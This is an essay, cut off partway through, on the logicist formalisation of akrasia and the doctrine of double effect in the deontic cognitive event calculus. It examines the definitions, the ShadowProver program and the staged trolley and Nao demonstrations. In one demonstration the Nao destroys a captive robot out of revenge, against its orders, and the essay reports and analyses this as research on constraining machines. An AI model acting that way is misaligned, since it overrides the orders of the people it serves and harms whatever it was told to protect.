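# Robot demonstrations of akrasia and the doctrine of double effect in deontic logic

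## The two moral ideas and the logic used to encode them

Akrasia and the doctrine of double effect are old ideas in moral philosophy. Akrasia, usually called weakness of will in English, is doing one thing while believing that one ought to do another. The doctrine of double effect permits some acts that do both good and harm, provided the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means to the good, and the good sufficiently outweighs the harm. In papers published in 2014 and 2017, Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute defined both ideas in a formal logic. A computer program can then try to prove from a list of stated facts that a given act meets one of the definitions.

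The demonstrations use two staged cases. In one, a Nao (a small commercial humanoid robot) has orders to detain an enemy robot, and the desires attributed to it include revenge. The Nao destroys its prisoner in the first run and keeps holding it in the second. In the other case, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. A bystander can divert it onto a second track, where it will kill one person. In a variant, there is no switch, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push that person into its path. The program classifies the diversion as permissible and the push as impermissible.

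Those are the answers the authors expected. The value of such answers outside the cases they wrote is harder to judge, and depends on which parts the prover worked out and which parts people typed in.

### Acting against one's own judgment

*Akratic Robots and the Computational Logic Thereof* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014) begins with a drinker named Jones. Jones knows that he ought not to drink until he passes out, and he sincerely wants not to, but he does it anyway in the company of hard-drinking friends. His behavior is puzzling because he carries on after concluding that, on balance, he should stop. If he merely thought the drinking unhealthy, there would be no puzzle, since people often rank health below pleasure and act accordingly.

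The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential definition of akratic action in 1970, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out. An agent acts akratically in doing *b* if the agent does *b* intentionally, believes some alternative *a* is open, and judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better.

Some philosophers, including Plato's Socrates, have denied that anyone ever meets these conditions. R. M. Hare argued for this view in the twentieth century. He held that a judgment like "I ought to do *a*" is meant to guide conduct, so it must settle the question "What shall I do?". Only a command to oneself, "Let me do *a*", settles that question, and sincerely accepting such a command means carrying it out if one can. So a person who can do *a* but doesn't never really judged that they ought to. On this view, Jones either cannot resist his craving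 or is using "ought" to report what other people would say.

This is hard to reconcile with ordinary life. People often give in to temptation calmly, without any irresistible urge, while sincerely holding their better judgment. Davidson tried to keep a link between judgment and motivation but loosen it enough to allow for cases like Jones's. His weak-willed agent judges that *a* is better in light of all the reasons considered, but does not draw the unconditional conclusion that *a* is better.

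Anyone who programs akrasia has to take a side in this dispute. If the program's rules always derive "I will" from "I ought", Hare's view is true of the robot by design. If no rule connects the two, the robot's moral beliefs don't affect what it does.

### Harm as a side effect

Thomas Aquinas is usually credited with the doctrine of double effect, which he introduced in discussing killing in self-defence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill to save himself, because the act comes from excessive self-love. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. The defender intends to save his own life and does not intend the attacker's death. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than necessary acts unlawfully.

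Modern versions turn this into a checklist. Joseph Mangan's, from 1949, has four conditions:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect does not produce the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die, while the other bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. Even if both raids kill the same number of people, the doctrine can permit the first and rules out the second, because only the second pilot needs the deaths. The trolley cases differ in the same way. Diverting the trolley would save the two people even if the second track were empty, but saving them by pushing someone off the bridge requires that person to be there.

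In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) give two reasons for choosing this doctrine over a whole ethical theory. Experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues found that people's verdicts on trolley problems followed the doctrine regardless of their ethical background, and many legal systems rely on it. The first reason is weaker than it looks because philosophers still disagree about whether the doctrine explains the trolley verdicts. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make the cases famous, came to think that a bystander should not turn the switch.

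Condition 2 also has problems. Critics point to a problem of closeness, in which some harms are so closely tied to the agent's chosen means that nobody has found a principled way to say whether the agent intends them or only foresees them. Joshua Knobe's experiments also suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, many would say that someone who steers a trolley into a workman to spare a rare wildflower meant to kill him, but would not say this of someone who made the same turn to save five lives. This matters for programming because somebody has to tell the machine what the agent intends, or supply rules from which the intention follows. A person who already thinks the push is wrong may describe the death as intended for that reason.

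### Events, times and states of mind

Both ideas concern an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, at particular times, about actions and their results. The Rensselaer group expresses these in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). "Deontic" means related to duty, and "cognitive" refers to states of mind. DCEC contains the event calculus, an older system for reasoning about change.

The event calculus represents moments, events and fluents. A fluent is a condition that can hold at one time and not at another, such as a person being dead or a trolley being on a certain track. The formula happens(*e*, *t*) means that event *e* occurs at moment *t*, and holds(*f*, *t*) means that fluent *f* holds at *t*. Two further relations, initiates and terminates, specify which fluents an event starts and ends. If throwing a switch initiates "the trolley is on track 2", that fluent holds after the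 switch is thrown until some event terminates it. Because fluents persist by default, a description of a case need not state at every moment what has stayed the same. A program can step through a short story and work out which fluents hold at the end.

DCEC adds agents and types of action. "Switch" is an action type, and action(*a*, switch) is the event of agent *a* doing it. Every symbol has a type, much as in a typed programming language, so a formula in which a track intends something is not even grammatical. On top of this come the operators for states of mind and duty:

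| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| **P**(*a*, *t*, φ) | At time *t*, agent *a* perceives that φ |
| **K**(*a*, *t*, φ) | At time *t*, *a* knows that φ |
| **B**(*a*, *t*, φ) | At time *t*, *a* believes that φ |
| **D**(*a*, *t*, φ) | At time *t*, *a* desires that φ |
| **I**(*a*, *t*, φ) | At time *t*, *a* intends that φ |
| **O**(*a*, *t*, φ, ψ) | At time *t*, if φ is the case, *a* ought to see to it that ψ |

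There are also operators for common knowledge and for one agent telling another something. The operators nest, which is where most of the expressive power comes from. Here is a formula of the kind the akrasia definition uses, as it appears in Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces pages of the 2014 paper:

**B**(I, now, **O**(I\*, *t*, φ, happens(action(I\*, α), *t*)))

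If φ is "I have a prisoner" and α is "hold the prisoner without harming it", the formula reads "I believe now that, if I have a prisoner, I myself ought to hold it without harming it at time *t*."

The star stands for "myself". A robot could believe that unit 7 ought to stand guard without believing that it is itself unit 7, and then the belief would give it no reason to move. The version of the calculus that includes the star is called DCEC\*.

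The obligation operator includes a condition because the simpler "ought" of standard deontic logic, which has none, leads to well-known contradictions. A typical source is a duty that arises from breaking another duty. For example, an agent ought not to injure the prisoner, but if it does, it ought to treat the wound. Prohibition needs no operator of its own, since a forbidden act is one the agent ought not to do.

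Words like "desire" mean less here than they do in ordinary speech. Attributing a desire to the robot means deriving a formula containing **D** from its stored formulas. Bringsjord holds that robots cannot be persons, and the 2014 paper claims to model only a "purely intellectual" akrasia, without the surge of feeling that people experience.

### Why knowledge is not an ordinary predicate

It would be simpler to treat "knows" as one more relation, like "is heavier than", and hand everything to standard first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some" and ordinary predicates, for which good theorem provers exist. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show what goes wrong with a five-line proof about a murder:

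1. The detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. (Given.)
2. The detective does not know that Moe is the killer. (Given.)
3. Moe is the owner of the knife. (Given.)
4. The detective knows that Moe is the killer. (From 1 and 3.)
5. Contradiction. (From 2 and 4.)

The three given statements can all be true, as they normally are halfway through a murder inquiry. The error is in line 4, where the logic replaces "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" because both refer to the same man. That swap is safe in "the owner of the knife is tall" but not inside "the detective knows that …". It is also unsafe inside statements about what someone believes, desires or intends. Logicians call such contexts intensional (spelled with an *s* and unrelated to intentions), and a logic for them has to block the swap.

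In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned as in line 4 could prove that any action is permissible.

### Meaning through rules of proof

DCEC defines operators like **K** entirely by the inference rules that govern them, an approach logicians call proof-theoretic semantics. It rejects the usual possible-worlds approach, in which an agent knows φ if φ is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. Under DCEC's rules, an agent knows what it perceives and believes what it knows, and whatever it knows is true. If one agent tells another that φ, the hearer comes to believe that the speaker believes φ.

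This makes the system easy to extend, since a new operator needs only new rules. But the rules have to be right, because there is no separate account of knowledge to check them against. Some are plainly idealisations. Agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which no human does, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend this as a better model of organisations and other deliberate actors. A more consequential idealisation is that an agent in DCEC never misperceives anything. This follows from the first and third rules above, since perceiving leads to knowing and only truths can be known.

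### ShadowProver

A program called ShadowProver constructs the proofs by alternating between two kinds of step. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe two obvious alternatives and their drawbacks. Treating the operators as ordinary predicates is fast but runs into the knife problem. Writing out the whole theory of proof inside first-order logic and reasoning about it there is accurate but slow.

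Before the first kind of step, the program "shadows" the input by replacing every formula that begins with an operator with a single meaningless letter. In the murder case, "the detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes *p*, and "the detective knows that Moe is the killer" becomes *q*. The program then gives *p*, not-*q*, and "Moe is the owner of the knife" to SNARK, an ordinary first-order prover. SNARK cannot replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" inside *p*, so no contradiction appears.

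If SNARK fails to prove the goal, ShadowProver applies whatever operator rules fit the unshadowed formulas. Because whatever the detective knows is true, ShadowProver can add the plain statement "the owner of the knife is the killer". It also reasons forward inside each agent's beliefs, using a fresh copy of the same procedure. Then it shadows the enlarged set and calls SNARK again. SNARK can now prove that Moe is the killer but still cannot prove that the detective knows it, and both results are correct. The loop ends when SNARK proves the goal or the rules add nothing new.

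The search for a proof may also never end. DCEC contains first-order logic, which is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows. Govindarajulu and colleagues also left for later the proof that their algorithm is sound (it derives only what the rules allow) and complete (it derives everything they allow). These limits cast little doubt on a short derivation that a person can check by hand, but they matter more for a robot that must have an answer before it moves.

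### From obligation to intention

Both demonstrations turn on what the agent intends, and one rule does a good deal of that work. In the list reproduced by Bringsjord and Giancola it has three premises and a conclusion:

```
B(a, t, φ)
B(a, t, O(a*, t, φ, happens(action(a*, α), t′)))
O(a, t, φ, happens(action(a*, α), t′))
------------------------------------------------
K(a, t, I(a*, t, happens(action(a*, α), t′)))
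```

In words: if an agent believes that the situation is φ, believes that in φ it ought to do α, and really ought to do α in φ, then it knows that it intends to do α. Since known things are true, it does intend it. In the trolley case the authors state as a fact that the agent ought to save the two people on the track and that it believes so. The rule then yields the intention to save them. (The published grammar allows only actions in the last slot of an obligation, while the trolley formula puts a state of affairs there, that neither person is ever dead. For these two cases the mismatch is probably harmless.)

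Because of the third premise, a robot that sincerely but wrongly believes it has a duty oddly gets no intention from this rule. The premise requires the "real" obligation to be in the robot's store of formulas or to follow from them, and in the trolley case it is there because a person wrote it in. Govindarajulu and colleagues dropped the premise in their simplified 2019 calculus, where believing in an obligation, rightly or wrongly, is enough to produce a goal.

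The rule also revives the disagreement between Hare and Davidson. Under a neighbouring rule in the 2014 list, an agent that intends an action perceives that the action happens. Perception implies knowledge and knowledge implies truth, so if the agent intends to act now, the action happens. In an example elsewhere in the slides, where a Nao dives to rescue a figure called Bert, "happens" also follows directly from "intends". Together, the printed rules imply that if an agent correctly believes it ought to do something now, it will do it, which is very nearly Hare's conclusion. A robot can be weak-willed without contradiction only if one of the three premises is missing, for instance when it believes in a duty that is not among the facts. If the facts include all three premises and the robot also does something that rules out the dutiful act, the facts contradict one another.

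### Where the programme came from and where it stands

Before DCEC, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that robots should perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans, and worked through an example set in an intensive care unit. The 2014 paper lists that article and a 2005 paper by the same three researchers among its roots. DCEC belongs to a family of calculi that Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced in 2008 to model the test psychologists use to see whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief.

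The 2006 article contains the main argument for the whole approach. We can come to trust software by testing it repeatedly or by proving that it will behave. Software can pass every test and still fail on the next case, so Bringsjord and colleagues want proof where lives are at stake. They are right about tests, but their proofs rely on premises that include formulas describing the robot's surroundings, down to the floor plan of the hospital, and someone has to establish those premises by observation.

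The same article calls for proofs that human overseers can follow, and rejects resolution, the technique behind many automatic provers, as impenetrable to nearly everyone. The 2019 calculus nevertheless uses resolution for its first-order reasoning. Work on readability has continued, and the *Publication List* of the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab includes a 2022 paper on turning such proofs into plain English.

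The Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, partly funded the 2006 work. The US Office of Naval Research funded the akrasia work through a grant shared by Rensselaer, Matthias Scheutz's robotics group at Tufts University and the psychologist Bertram Malle at Brown. Knobe, of the wildflower-type experiments, was a consultant. The same office funded the double-effect paper. Military use was a consideration from the start, and the 2014 paper warns that a single akratic act by an autonomous battlefield robot could affect millions of lives.

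The RAIR Lab now lists that grant project among its past projects. The group went on to formalise self-sacrifice, virtue ethics and the doctrine of triple effect, a relative of double effect. It then moved towards the question of what a machine should do when its information is doubtful, which the two demonstrations leave out. *Automated Argument Adjudication to Solve Ethical Problems in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers an agent that has to solve an ethical problem using possibly conflicting reports from other agents. *Argument-Based Inductive Logics, with Coverage of Compromised Perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) addresses cases in which perception itself is unreliable.

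Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues make the larger claim as strongly as before in *Only Logic Can Save Us From Powerful-and-Autonomous AI & Robots*, a 150-page book that Springer scheduled for May 2026. It makes the case to general readers through *Star Trek* episodes. Its subtitle, *Making Morally X Machines*, is also the name of a four-step recipe in the 2019 slides: choose an ethical theory and code, formalise and automate them, build the result into the robot's operating system, and install that system in a working robot. Bringsjord was still teaching logic-based AI at Rensselaer in the 2025–26 academic year.

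## How akrasia was defined for a theorem prover

In 2014, Bringsjord and colleagues defined akrasia in both English and the formal language DCEC\*. A theorem prover can use only the formal version, so the English serves mainly as a check on it. The two versions differ in several places, and the formal one is nearly always weaker.

### Eight conditions in English

The definition follows Augustine's idea of akrasia rather than that of Socrates and Aristotle. Daniel Thero, one of the paper's four authors, later explained the difference in *Two Varieties of Akrasia* (2024). In the kind described by Socrates and Aristotle, which Thero calls Greek akrasia, desire interferes with the agent's beliefs, so that the wrong act seems acceptable at the moment of action. In Augustinian akrasia, the agent still believes the act is wrong, but the will fails. Augustine's example was a theft of pears in his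 youth. He recalled knowing that the theft was wicked and enjoying it for that reason.

The slides of Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce both versions of the definition. Call the forbidden act *f* and the obligatory act *o*. In English, *f* is akratic if and only if:

1. The agent believes that it ought to do *o*.
2. The agent desires to do *f*.
3. Doing *f* entails not doing *o*.
4. The agent knows that doing *f* entails not doing *o*.
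5. When the agent does *f*, its desire to do *f* overrides its belief that it ought to do *o*.
6. The agent does *f*.
7. Doing *f* results from the desire to do *f*.
8. At some later time, the agent believes that it ought to have done *o* instead of *f*.

An everyday example meets all eight conditions. Dana drives a school bus and is due at the depot at five in the morning. At ten in the evening she believes that she ought to go to bed at eleven. She also wants to start another episode of a series at eleven, and she knows she can't do both. At eleven she starts the episode because she wants to see it, and at breakfast she thinks she should have gone to bed.

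The paper's opening examples fit the definition less well. Jones, the drinker, sincerely desires not to drink himself unconscious, and the robot in the paper's abstract desires to refrain from firing on its prisoners. Condition 2 requires a desire to do the forbidden thing, but neither description includes one. Presumably Jones also wants the drinks, since people often have both desires, but none of the eight conditions includes a desire to refrain.

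### The same conditions in the calculus

The formal version treats a robot as a permanent base layer plus modules that engineers can add or remove. A set of formulas describes each part. The robot is akratic if and only if the following can be derived from all those formulas taken together:

```
D1   B(I, now, O(I*, t_o, Φ, happens(action(I*, o), t_o)))
D2   D(I, now, holds(does(I*, f), t_f))
D3   happens(action(I*, f), t_f) → ¬happens(action(I*, o), t_o)
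D4   K(I, now, D3)
D5   I(I, t_f, happens(action(I*, f), t_f))
       ∧ ¬I(I, t_f, happens(action(I*, o), t_o))
D6   happens(action(I*, f), t_f)
D7a  Γ ∪ {D2} ⊢ happens(action(I*, f), t_f)
D7b  Γ − {D2} ⊬ happens(action(I*, f), t_f)
D8   B(I, later, O(I*, t_o, Φ, happens(action(I*, o), t_o)))
```

The letter I is the operator "intends" when it comes before a bracket, and the robot's term for itself when it comes inside one. The signs ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", and Γ is the robot's set of formulas. The sign ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". The four times, in order, are "now", the times of the two acts, and "later".

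**D1** is weaker than condition 1. It contains a belief of the form "if Φ, I ought to do *o*", but none of the other formulas requires the robot to believe Φ. Dana believes that if she has an early shift, she ought to go to bed at eleven. She still believes this on Friday, when she has no shift the next day and stays up with a clear conscience. D1 still holds then, and the other formulas can too. Adding the formula **B**(I, now, Φ) would rule out cases like this.

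**D2** needs the extra term "does" because the grammar of DCEC\* allows an agent to desire only that a fluent hold, and an action is an event. The paper therefore introduces a fluent, does(*a*, α), defined to hold exactly when agent *a* performs α.

**D3** replaces "entails" with the arrow of elementary logic, the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. It can therefore be true when the two acts are unrelated. Suppose that at ten Dana is on a broken-down train and knows she won't go to bed at eleven, though she still thinks she ought to. At eleven she eats a packet of crisps because she wants them. "If I eat the crisps at eleven, I don't go to bed at eleven" is true because she doesn't go to bed. She also knows it, so **D4** holds as well. The other formulas can hold too, and eating the crisps then counts as akratic.

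The paper calls this arrow "notoriously inexpressive" because it cannot represent claims about what would have happened otherwise. It describes plans for a further layer of the logic with stronger conditionals, but the definition of akrasia doesn't use that layer.

D6 matches condition 6. D8 is D1 with a later time in the first slot, so regret here means still holding the earlier belief. D5 and D7 take longer to explain.

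### What each condition excludes

For a prover to reach a verdict on Dana, somebody has to type in her evening. Four facts are enough:

- At ten, Dana believes that if she has an early shift, she ought to go to bed at eleven.
- At ten, she desires to start an episode at eleven.
- At ten, she knows that if she starts an episode at eleven, she doesn't go to bed at eleven.
- If she has that desire, then at eleven she intends to start the episode and does not intend to go to bed.

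The first three facts are D1, D2 and D4. D3 follows from D4, because whatever an agent knows is true. D5 follows from the desire and the last fact. D6 follows from D5 by the printed rule that an agent that intends to act now does act. If the desire is removed, the prover can no longer derive the episode, as D7b requires.

D8 comes from D1, thanks to a rule about beliefs at different times. If an agent believes "if φ then ψ" at one time and φ at another, the rule gives it the belief ψ at a third. Put φ in both places and the agent goes on believing φ. (One printing of the rule has an obvious slip in the last letter, so this is a reading of what the authors meant.)

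Dropping each condition in turn shows which cases it alone excludes. In the calculus, about half of the conditions exclude only cases that the others already exclude.

| Dropped | Case that would then count in ordinary life | Needed in the calculus? |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Dana learns only at breakfast that she had an early shift | Yes |
| D2 | She has no wish to watch anything | No: D6 and D7b together require a stored desire |
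| D3 | She could have done both | No: D4 implies it |
| D4 | She wrongly believes that she can do both | Yes |
| D5 | Reaching eagerly for the remote to check what is on next, she starts the episode by accident | Yes |
| D6 | She means to watch, but the power fails | No: D5 implies it |
| D7a | None | No: D6 implies it |
| D7b | She wants to watch, but starts the episode only because her sister insists | Yes |
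| D8 | At breakfast she considers the evening well spent | No, if beliefs persist |

So the definition needs only D1, D4, D5 and D7b. The other conditions are redundant, though spelling them out may help a reader. But D8 is redundant because of a limitation in the calculus, which doesn't let an agent drop a belief. The agent can therefore never change its mind about what it ought to have done, or suffer the momentary loss of belief that Thero calls Greek akrasia. Thero's 2024 definition stops at the moment of action and leaves out later regret. He does give the argument for including it, which is that on Aristotle's classification a person who never regrets such acts looks vicious, and akrasia is supposed to be different from vice.

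The four facts about Dana leave out her belief that she has an early shift and her actual obligation to go to bed if she has one. Anyone telling the story would add both. Adding them makes the rule from obligation to intention apply, and its result contradicts the fourth fact.

Dana still satisfies the definition. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover can derive D1 to D6 and D8, along with the conclusion that she went to bed on time. Deleting her desire removes the contradiction, so the episode is no longer derivable and D7b holds too. Her inconsistent facts, rather than a weak will, make her count as akratic. The definition needs a further clause requiring the robot's formulas to be consistent.

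### Testing for the desire by removing it

Condition 7 requires that the agent does *f* because it wants to. DCEC\* has no operator for a state of mind causing an act, so the condition is defined outside the language by comparing two proofs. The act must be derivable when the desire is among the premises (D7a) but not when the desire is removed (D7b). Lawyers use a similar test when they ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The means test in the later work on double effect also involves removing something and deriving again.

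This is a sensible way to capture "because" in a theorem prover, and it handles the case in which Dana's sister is the real reason. But it has the familiar weakness of but-for tests. Suppose Dana wants to see the episode and also wants to annoy her neighbour with the noise, and either desire alone would be enough. If one is removed, the other still leads to the act, so D7b fails for both. Under this definition, an agent with two temptations therefore counts as less akratic than an agent with one.

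The result also depends on how the facts are phrased. D2 requires only that the desire be derivable, but D7b deletes a particular formula from the list. If the list instead contains "Dana wants to see every episode as soon as she can", which implies her desire to see this one, D7b has nothing to delete. The act stays derivable, so Dana no longer counts as akratic, although nothing about her has changed.

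D7b is also hard to verify in practice, because it is a claim that no proof exists, and a prover that runs out of time has not established that. In a case with four facts, a person can check it by inspection.

Desire doesn't appear in any of the printed inference rules, so a desire in DCEC\* has no consequences until somebody writes a formula that gives it some, as Dana's fourth fact does. On a short story, the removal test mostly recovers a connection that the writer put in. It could be informative on a large collection of formulas written by many people, where nobody can see in advance what each desire leads to.

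### Desire overriding belief

The authors comment on only one of their eight conditions, the fifth, which they call "humbling, pure and simple". They admit that they treat "overriding" as a purely mechanical structure and that they despair of capturing the emotion of real akrasia in mathematics. Using the philosopher Ned Block's terms, they hope to formalise access consciousness (information being available for reasoning and action) and do not try to formalise phenomenal consciousness (what an experience feels like).

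Condition 5 and D5 differ more than this admission suggests. D5 contains no belief or desire. In it the robot intends *f* and doesn't intend *o*, which is its state after the overriding has happened. The paper nevertheless claims to represent every condition except the seventh directly in DCEC\*.

Together with the neighbouring conditions, D5 supplies some of what is missing. If the robot believed it ought to do *o*, wanted to do *f*, intended *f*, and would not have done *f* without the desire, then "the desire overrode the belief" is a fair summary of the result. But the conditions do not require the belief to have counteracted the desire at all. A robot whose beliefs about duty had no influence on its behaviour would also satisfy D5.

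D5 has no scale on which a desire can be strong or weak, though an account of overriding might be expected to include one. The word "intellectual" in the name for this kind of akrasia comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who designed OSCAR, a computer model of a rational agent. When present desires conflict in Pollock's model, the agent acts on the strongest, and a rational agent keeps the strength of a desire in line with the value of satisfying it. Hitchcock (2002), in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, objects that this leaves out something a rational agent needs. A person with a limited supply of water may have a fierce desire to drink it all now and only a weak desire to save some, and ought to be able to override the fierce desire on the basis of a judgment. Both Pollock's model and Hitchcock's objection require desires to differ in strength.

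The second half of D5 also requires more input than it appears to. The prover must derive that the robot does *not* intend *o*, and failing to find a proof of the intention isn't enough. The person entering the case must supply the absence of the intention as a fact, or a rule that lets the prover derive it.

The belief in D1 may also not belong to the same agent as the intention in D5, because D1 holds if the belief is derivable from the combined formulas of all the robot's parts. One module might store a rule of conduct that the module controlling the arms never uses. Eno Agolli, a philosopher at the City University of New York, studies a neighbouring problem, AI agents that keep a conclusion while judging it unjustified. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes the information a system contains, the information that shapes which conclusions it keeps,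 and the information available when it assesses itself. D1 tests only for the first. Two programs that never exchange data could therefore satisfy the whole list between them, and "badly integrated" seems a better description of that than "weak-willed".

### Does the definition capture akrasia?

Socrates and Hare would say that nothing could satisfy the list as intended. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates argues that bad things make people miserable and that nobody does what they believe will make them miserable, as Holton (2009) summarises it in *Akrasia*, a set of lecture notes. That argument hardly applies to a robot, which has no happiness to lose.

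A stronger objection comes from Hare's suggestion that people who act against an "ought" are often only reporting other people's opinions. A robot's belief about its duty is in its store because its makers put it there, so a sceptic like Hare could call D1 a record of the makers' opinion. The formalism cannot settle this, because deriving **B**(…) shows only that the formula follows under the rules, and Hare would dispute that those rules amount to sincere judgment.

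Davidson's definition has a clause that the eight conditions lack: the agent must believe that the better act is open to it. Without that clause, the conditions also cover people who could not have acted otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare's example was Medea, whom he considered powerless against her own passions. She could satisfy D1 to D8. Most philosophers want to distinguish compulsion from weakness because we blame people only for weakness. D7a makes this harder because it requires the act to follow logically from the desire and the background facts, which leaves an agent who has the desire no way to resist it.

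In other respects D1 and D5 look quite like Davidson's picture, in which an unconditional judgment about what is better amounts to an intention. In an example from Holton's notes, a weak-willed eater judges that, all things considered, it would be better to leave a cake, then forms the unconditional judgment to eat it only because it is delicious. The belief in D1 could stand for the first judgment, and the contrary intention in D5 for the second.

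But in Davidson's account, a weak-willed person violates a principle that a rational person follows, which is to act on all the available reasons. The closest equivalent in DCEC\* is the inference rule from obligation to intention, and an agent cannot violate an inference rule. That is why Dana's facts could not include her real obligation.

Conditions D1 to D8 also count as akratic some people whom Davidson had to exclude. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam tells a friend that he flatly thinks it best to abstain, but is drinking anyway. On Davidson's theory this is impossible, because that unconditional judgment would have stopped him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think cases like Sam's are possible. Given suitable facts, Sam satisfies D1 to D8. The conditions include only one kind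 of "ought" belief, so they don't distinguish Sam from Davidson's akratic agent, and they don't explain why either acts as he does.

### Broken resolutions and mistaken judgments

The philosopher Richard Holton argued that weakness of will differs from akrasia. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, imagines a man who eats meat despite being convinced that he should give it up. Holton would call him weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in, but not if he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, although his behaviour would then be odd and perhaps culpable. For Holton, being weak-willed means unreasonably abandoning a resolution, an intention formed partly to withstand expected temptations.

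The cheerful meat-eater passes the 2014 test if he keeps his belief about what he ought to do. The test has no place for a resolution, since the only intentions in it are those at the moment of action. Adding one would be easy: an earlier formula in which the agent intends *o*. (The printed rules would need a repair first, because under one of them an intention brings about the act.)

The opposite case is more worrying for an engineer. Someone may break a resolution while talking themselves out of the judgment behind it. That person is weak-willed on Holton's account but isn't acting against any present belief. A test based on D5 and a retained belief would not detect a robot that revised its view of its duty to suit its desires, though the robot would do the same damage.

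Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, partly withdrew the earlier claim after survey experiments on how people use the phrase. People were more likely to speak of weakness of will when someone acted against their own judgment or broke a resolution, but neither was enough by itself, and whether the act was morally good or bad also made a difference. Holton and May concluded that no simple set of necessary and sufficient conditions fits the ordinary idea. An "if and only if" definition therefore won't match everyday usage. This is a minor objection to the 2014 paper, because its aim was to give a precise version of one philosophical idea.

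A more serious problem is that preventing akrasia improves an agent's behavior only if its beliefs about duty are right. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it. Philosophers who doubt that akrasia is always irrational use him as an example, because his feelings are better than his judgment. The formal conditions require the agent to believe it has a duty, but the duty need not be real. Huck can satisfy them all if loyalty to Jim is the desire, and a device that stopped him from being akratic would have sent Jim back to slavery.

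### "Intellectual" akrasia

The paper responds to the objection that this account leaves out temptation by saying that it models only the "intellectual" version of akrasia. It adds that anyone who thinks robots could have real feelings can treat the work as assuming that they can't.

This seems right as a defence against the charge of leaving out a feeling. A robot can harm someone whether or not it feels anything, and an engineer can worry about its behaviour without a theory of consciousness.

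This answer is incomplete, because the struggle may be part of how self-control works. Holton argues that keeping a resolution takes effort and is more than a stronger desire beating a weaker one. He cites evidence that people's blood pressure and pulse rise when they regulate their emotions, attention or thoughts against their inclinations. He uses this and other considerations to argue that willpower is a separate faculty that affects what people do. If he is right, a model that leaves out the struggle also leaves out the faculty that sometimes lets people win it. The 2014 model need not reproduce that faculty in a robot, but it does need a substitute, and D1 to D8 only describe an agent that has already failed.

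## The robot tempted to harm its prisoner

Bringsjord and colleagues presented the definition of akrasia, along with a test case, at an engineering-ethics conference in Chicago in May 2014. The case involved revenge, a temptation that in their view human soldiers have mostly, but not always, resisted. A soldier with permission to kill an enemy he hates can take revenge without disobeying anyone, so they wrote a case in which the robot can take revenge only by overriding a direct order.

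### Robert and the sparkbots

The robot is a Nao called Robert. Its enemies are "sparkbots", small robots that can knock a Nao over by driving into it. In the story, which Bringsjord and Giancola's slides reproduce from the paper, at least one sparkbot has seriously injured Robert this way. Since then, Robert has had a lasting desire to destroy any sparkbot it can. The desire can range in strength from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible).

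In Sequence 1, Robert is ordered to detain any sparkbot it finds. It finds one, immobilises it and holds it, but then develops a deep desire for revenge. Robert proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, but does so anyway. In the definition's terms, harming the sparkbot is the forbidden act *f*, and continuing to hold it unharmed is the obligatory act *o*. In Sequence 2, Robert has the same desire but is running a layered ethical control system, and it continues to hold the prisoner.

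The scale of desire matters less than it seems to. Neither sequence specifies the desire's strength, and D1 to D8 don't depend on it, so strengths 1 and 4 would get the same verdict. At strength 5, the story is arguably about compulsion rather than akrasia.

The story also requires that Robert's proof be about what Robert *believes* its duty to be. If the proof established the duty itself, the facts of Sequence 1 would contradict one another, as the facts in Dana's case do once they include her real obligation.

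The paper also states that revenge is wrong. It says Kantians, believers in divine commands and often utilitarians would agree, but it does not argue the point because its aim is engineering. In the story, however, Robert's duty comes from the order. If he had been ordered to destroy every sparkbot on sight, revenge and duty would have coincided, and destroying a helpless sparkbot would not have counted as akratic unless someone had separately entered a duty to spare captives.

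### What holds Robert back

The control system in Sequence 2 has four layers, which Bringsjord and colleagues call the ethical stack. Information from DIARC, the robot architecture of Scheutz's group at Tufts, goes first to a fast, shallow filter. Its design follows the software framework behind Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. If the filter flags the situation as ethically charged, a second layer searches for a similar past case. If that gives no confident answer, the third layer reasons in DCEC\*. The fourth would add the stronger conditionals that DCEC\* lacks.

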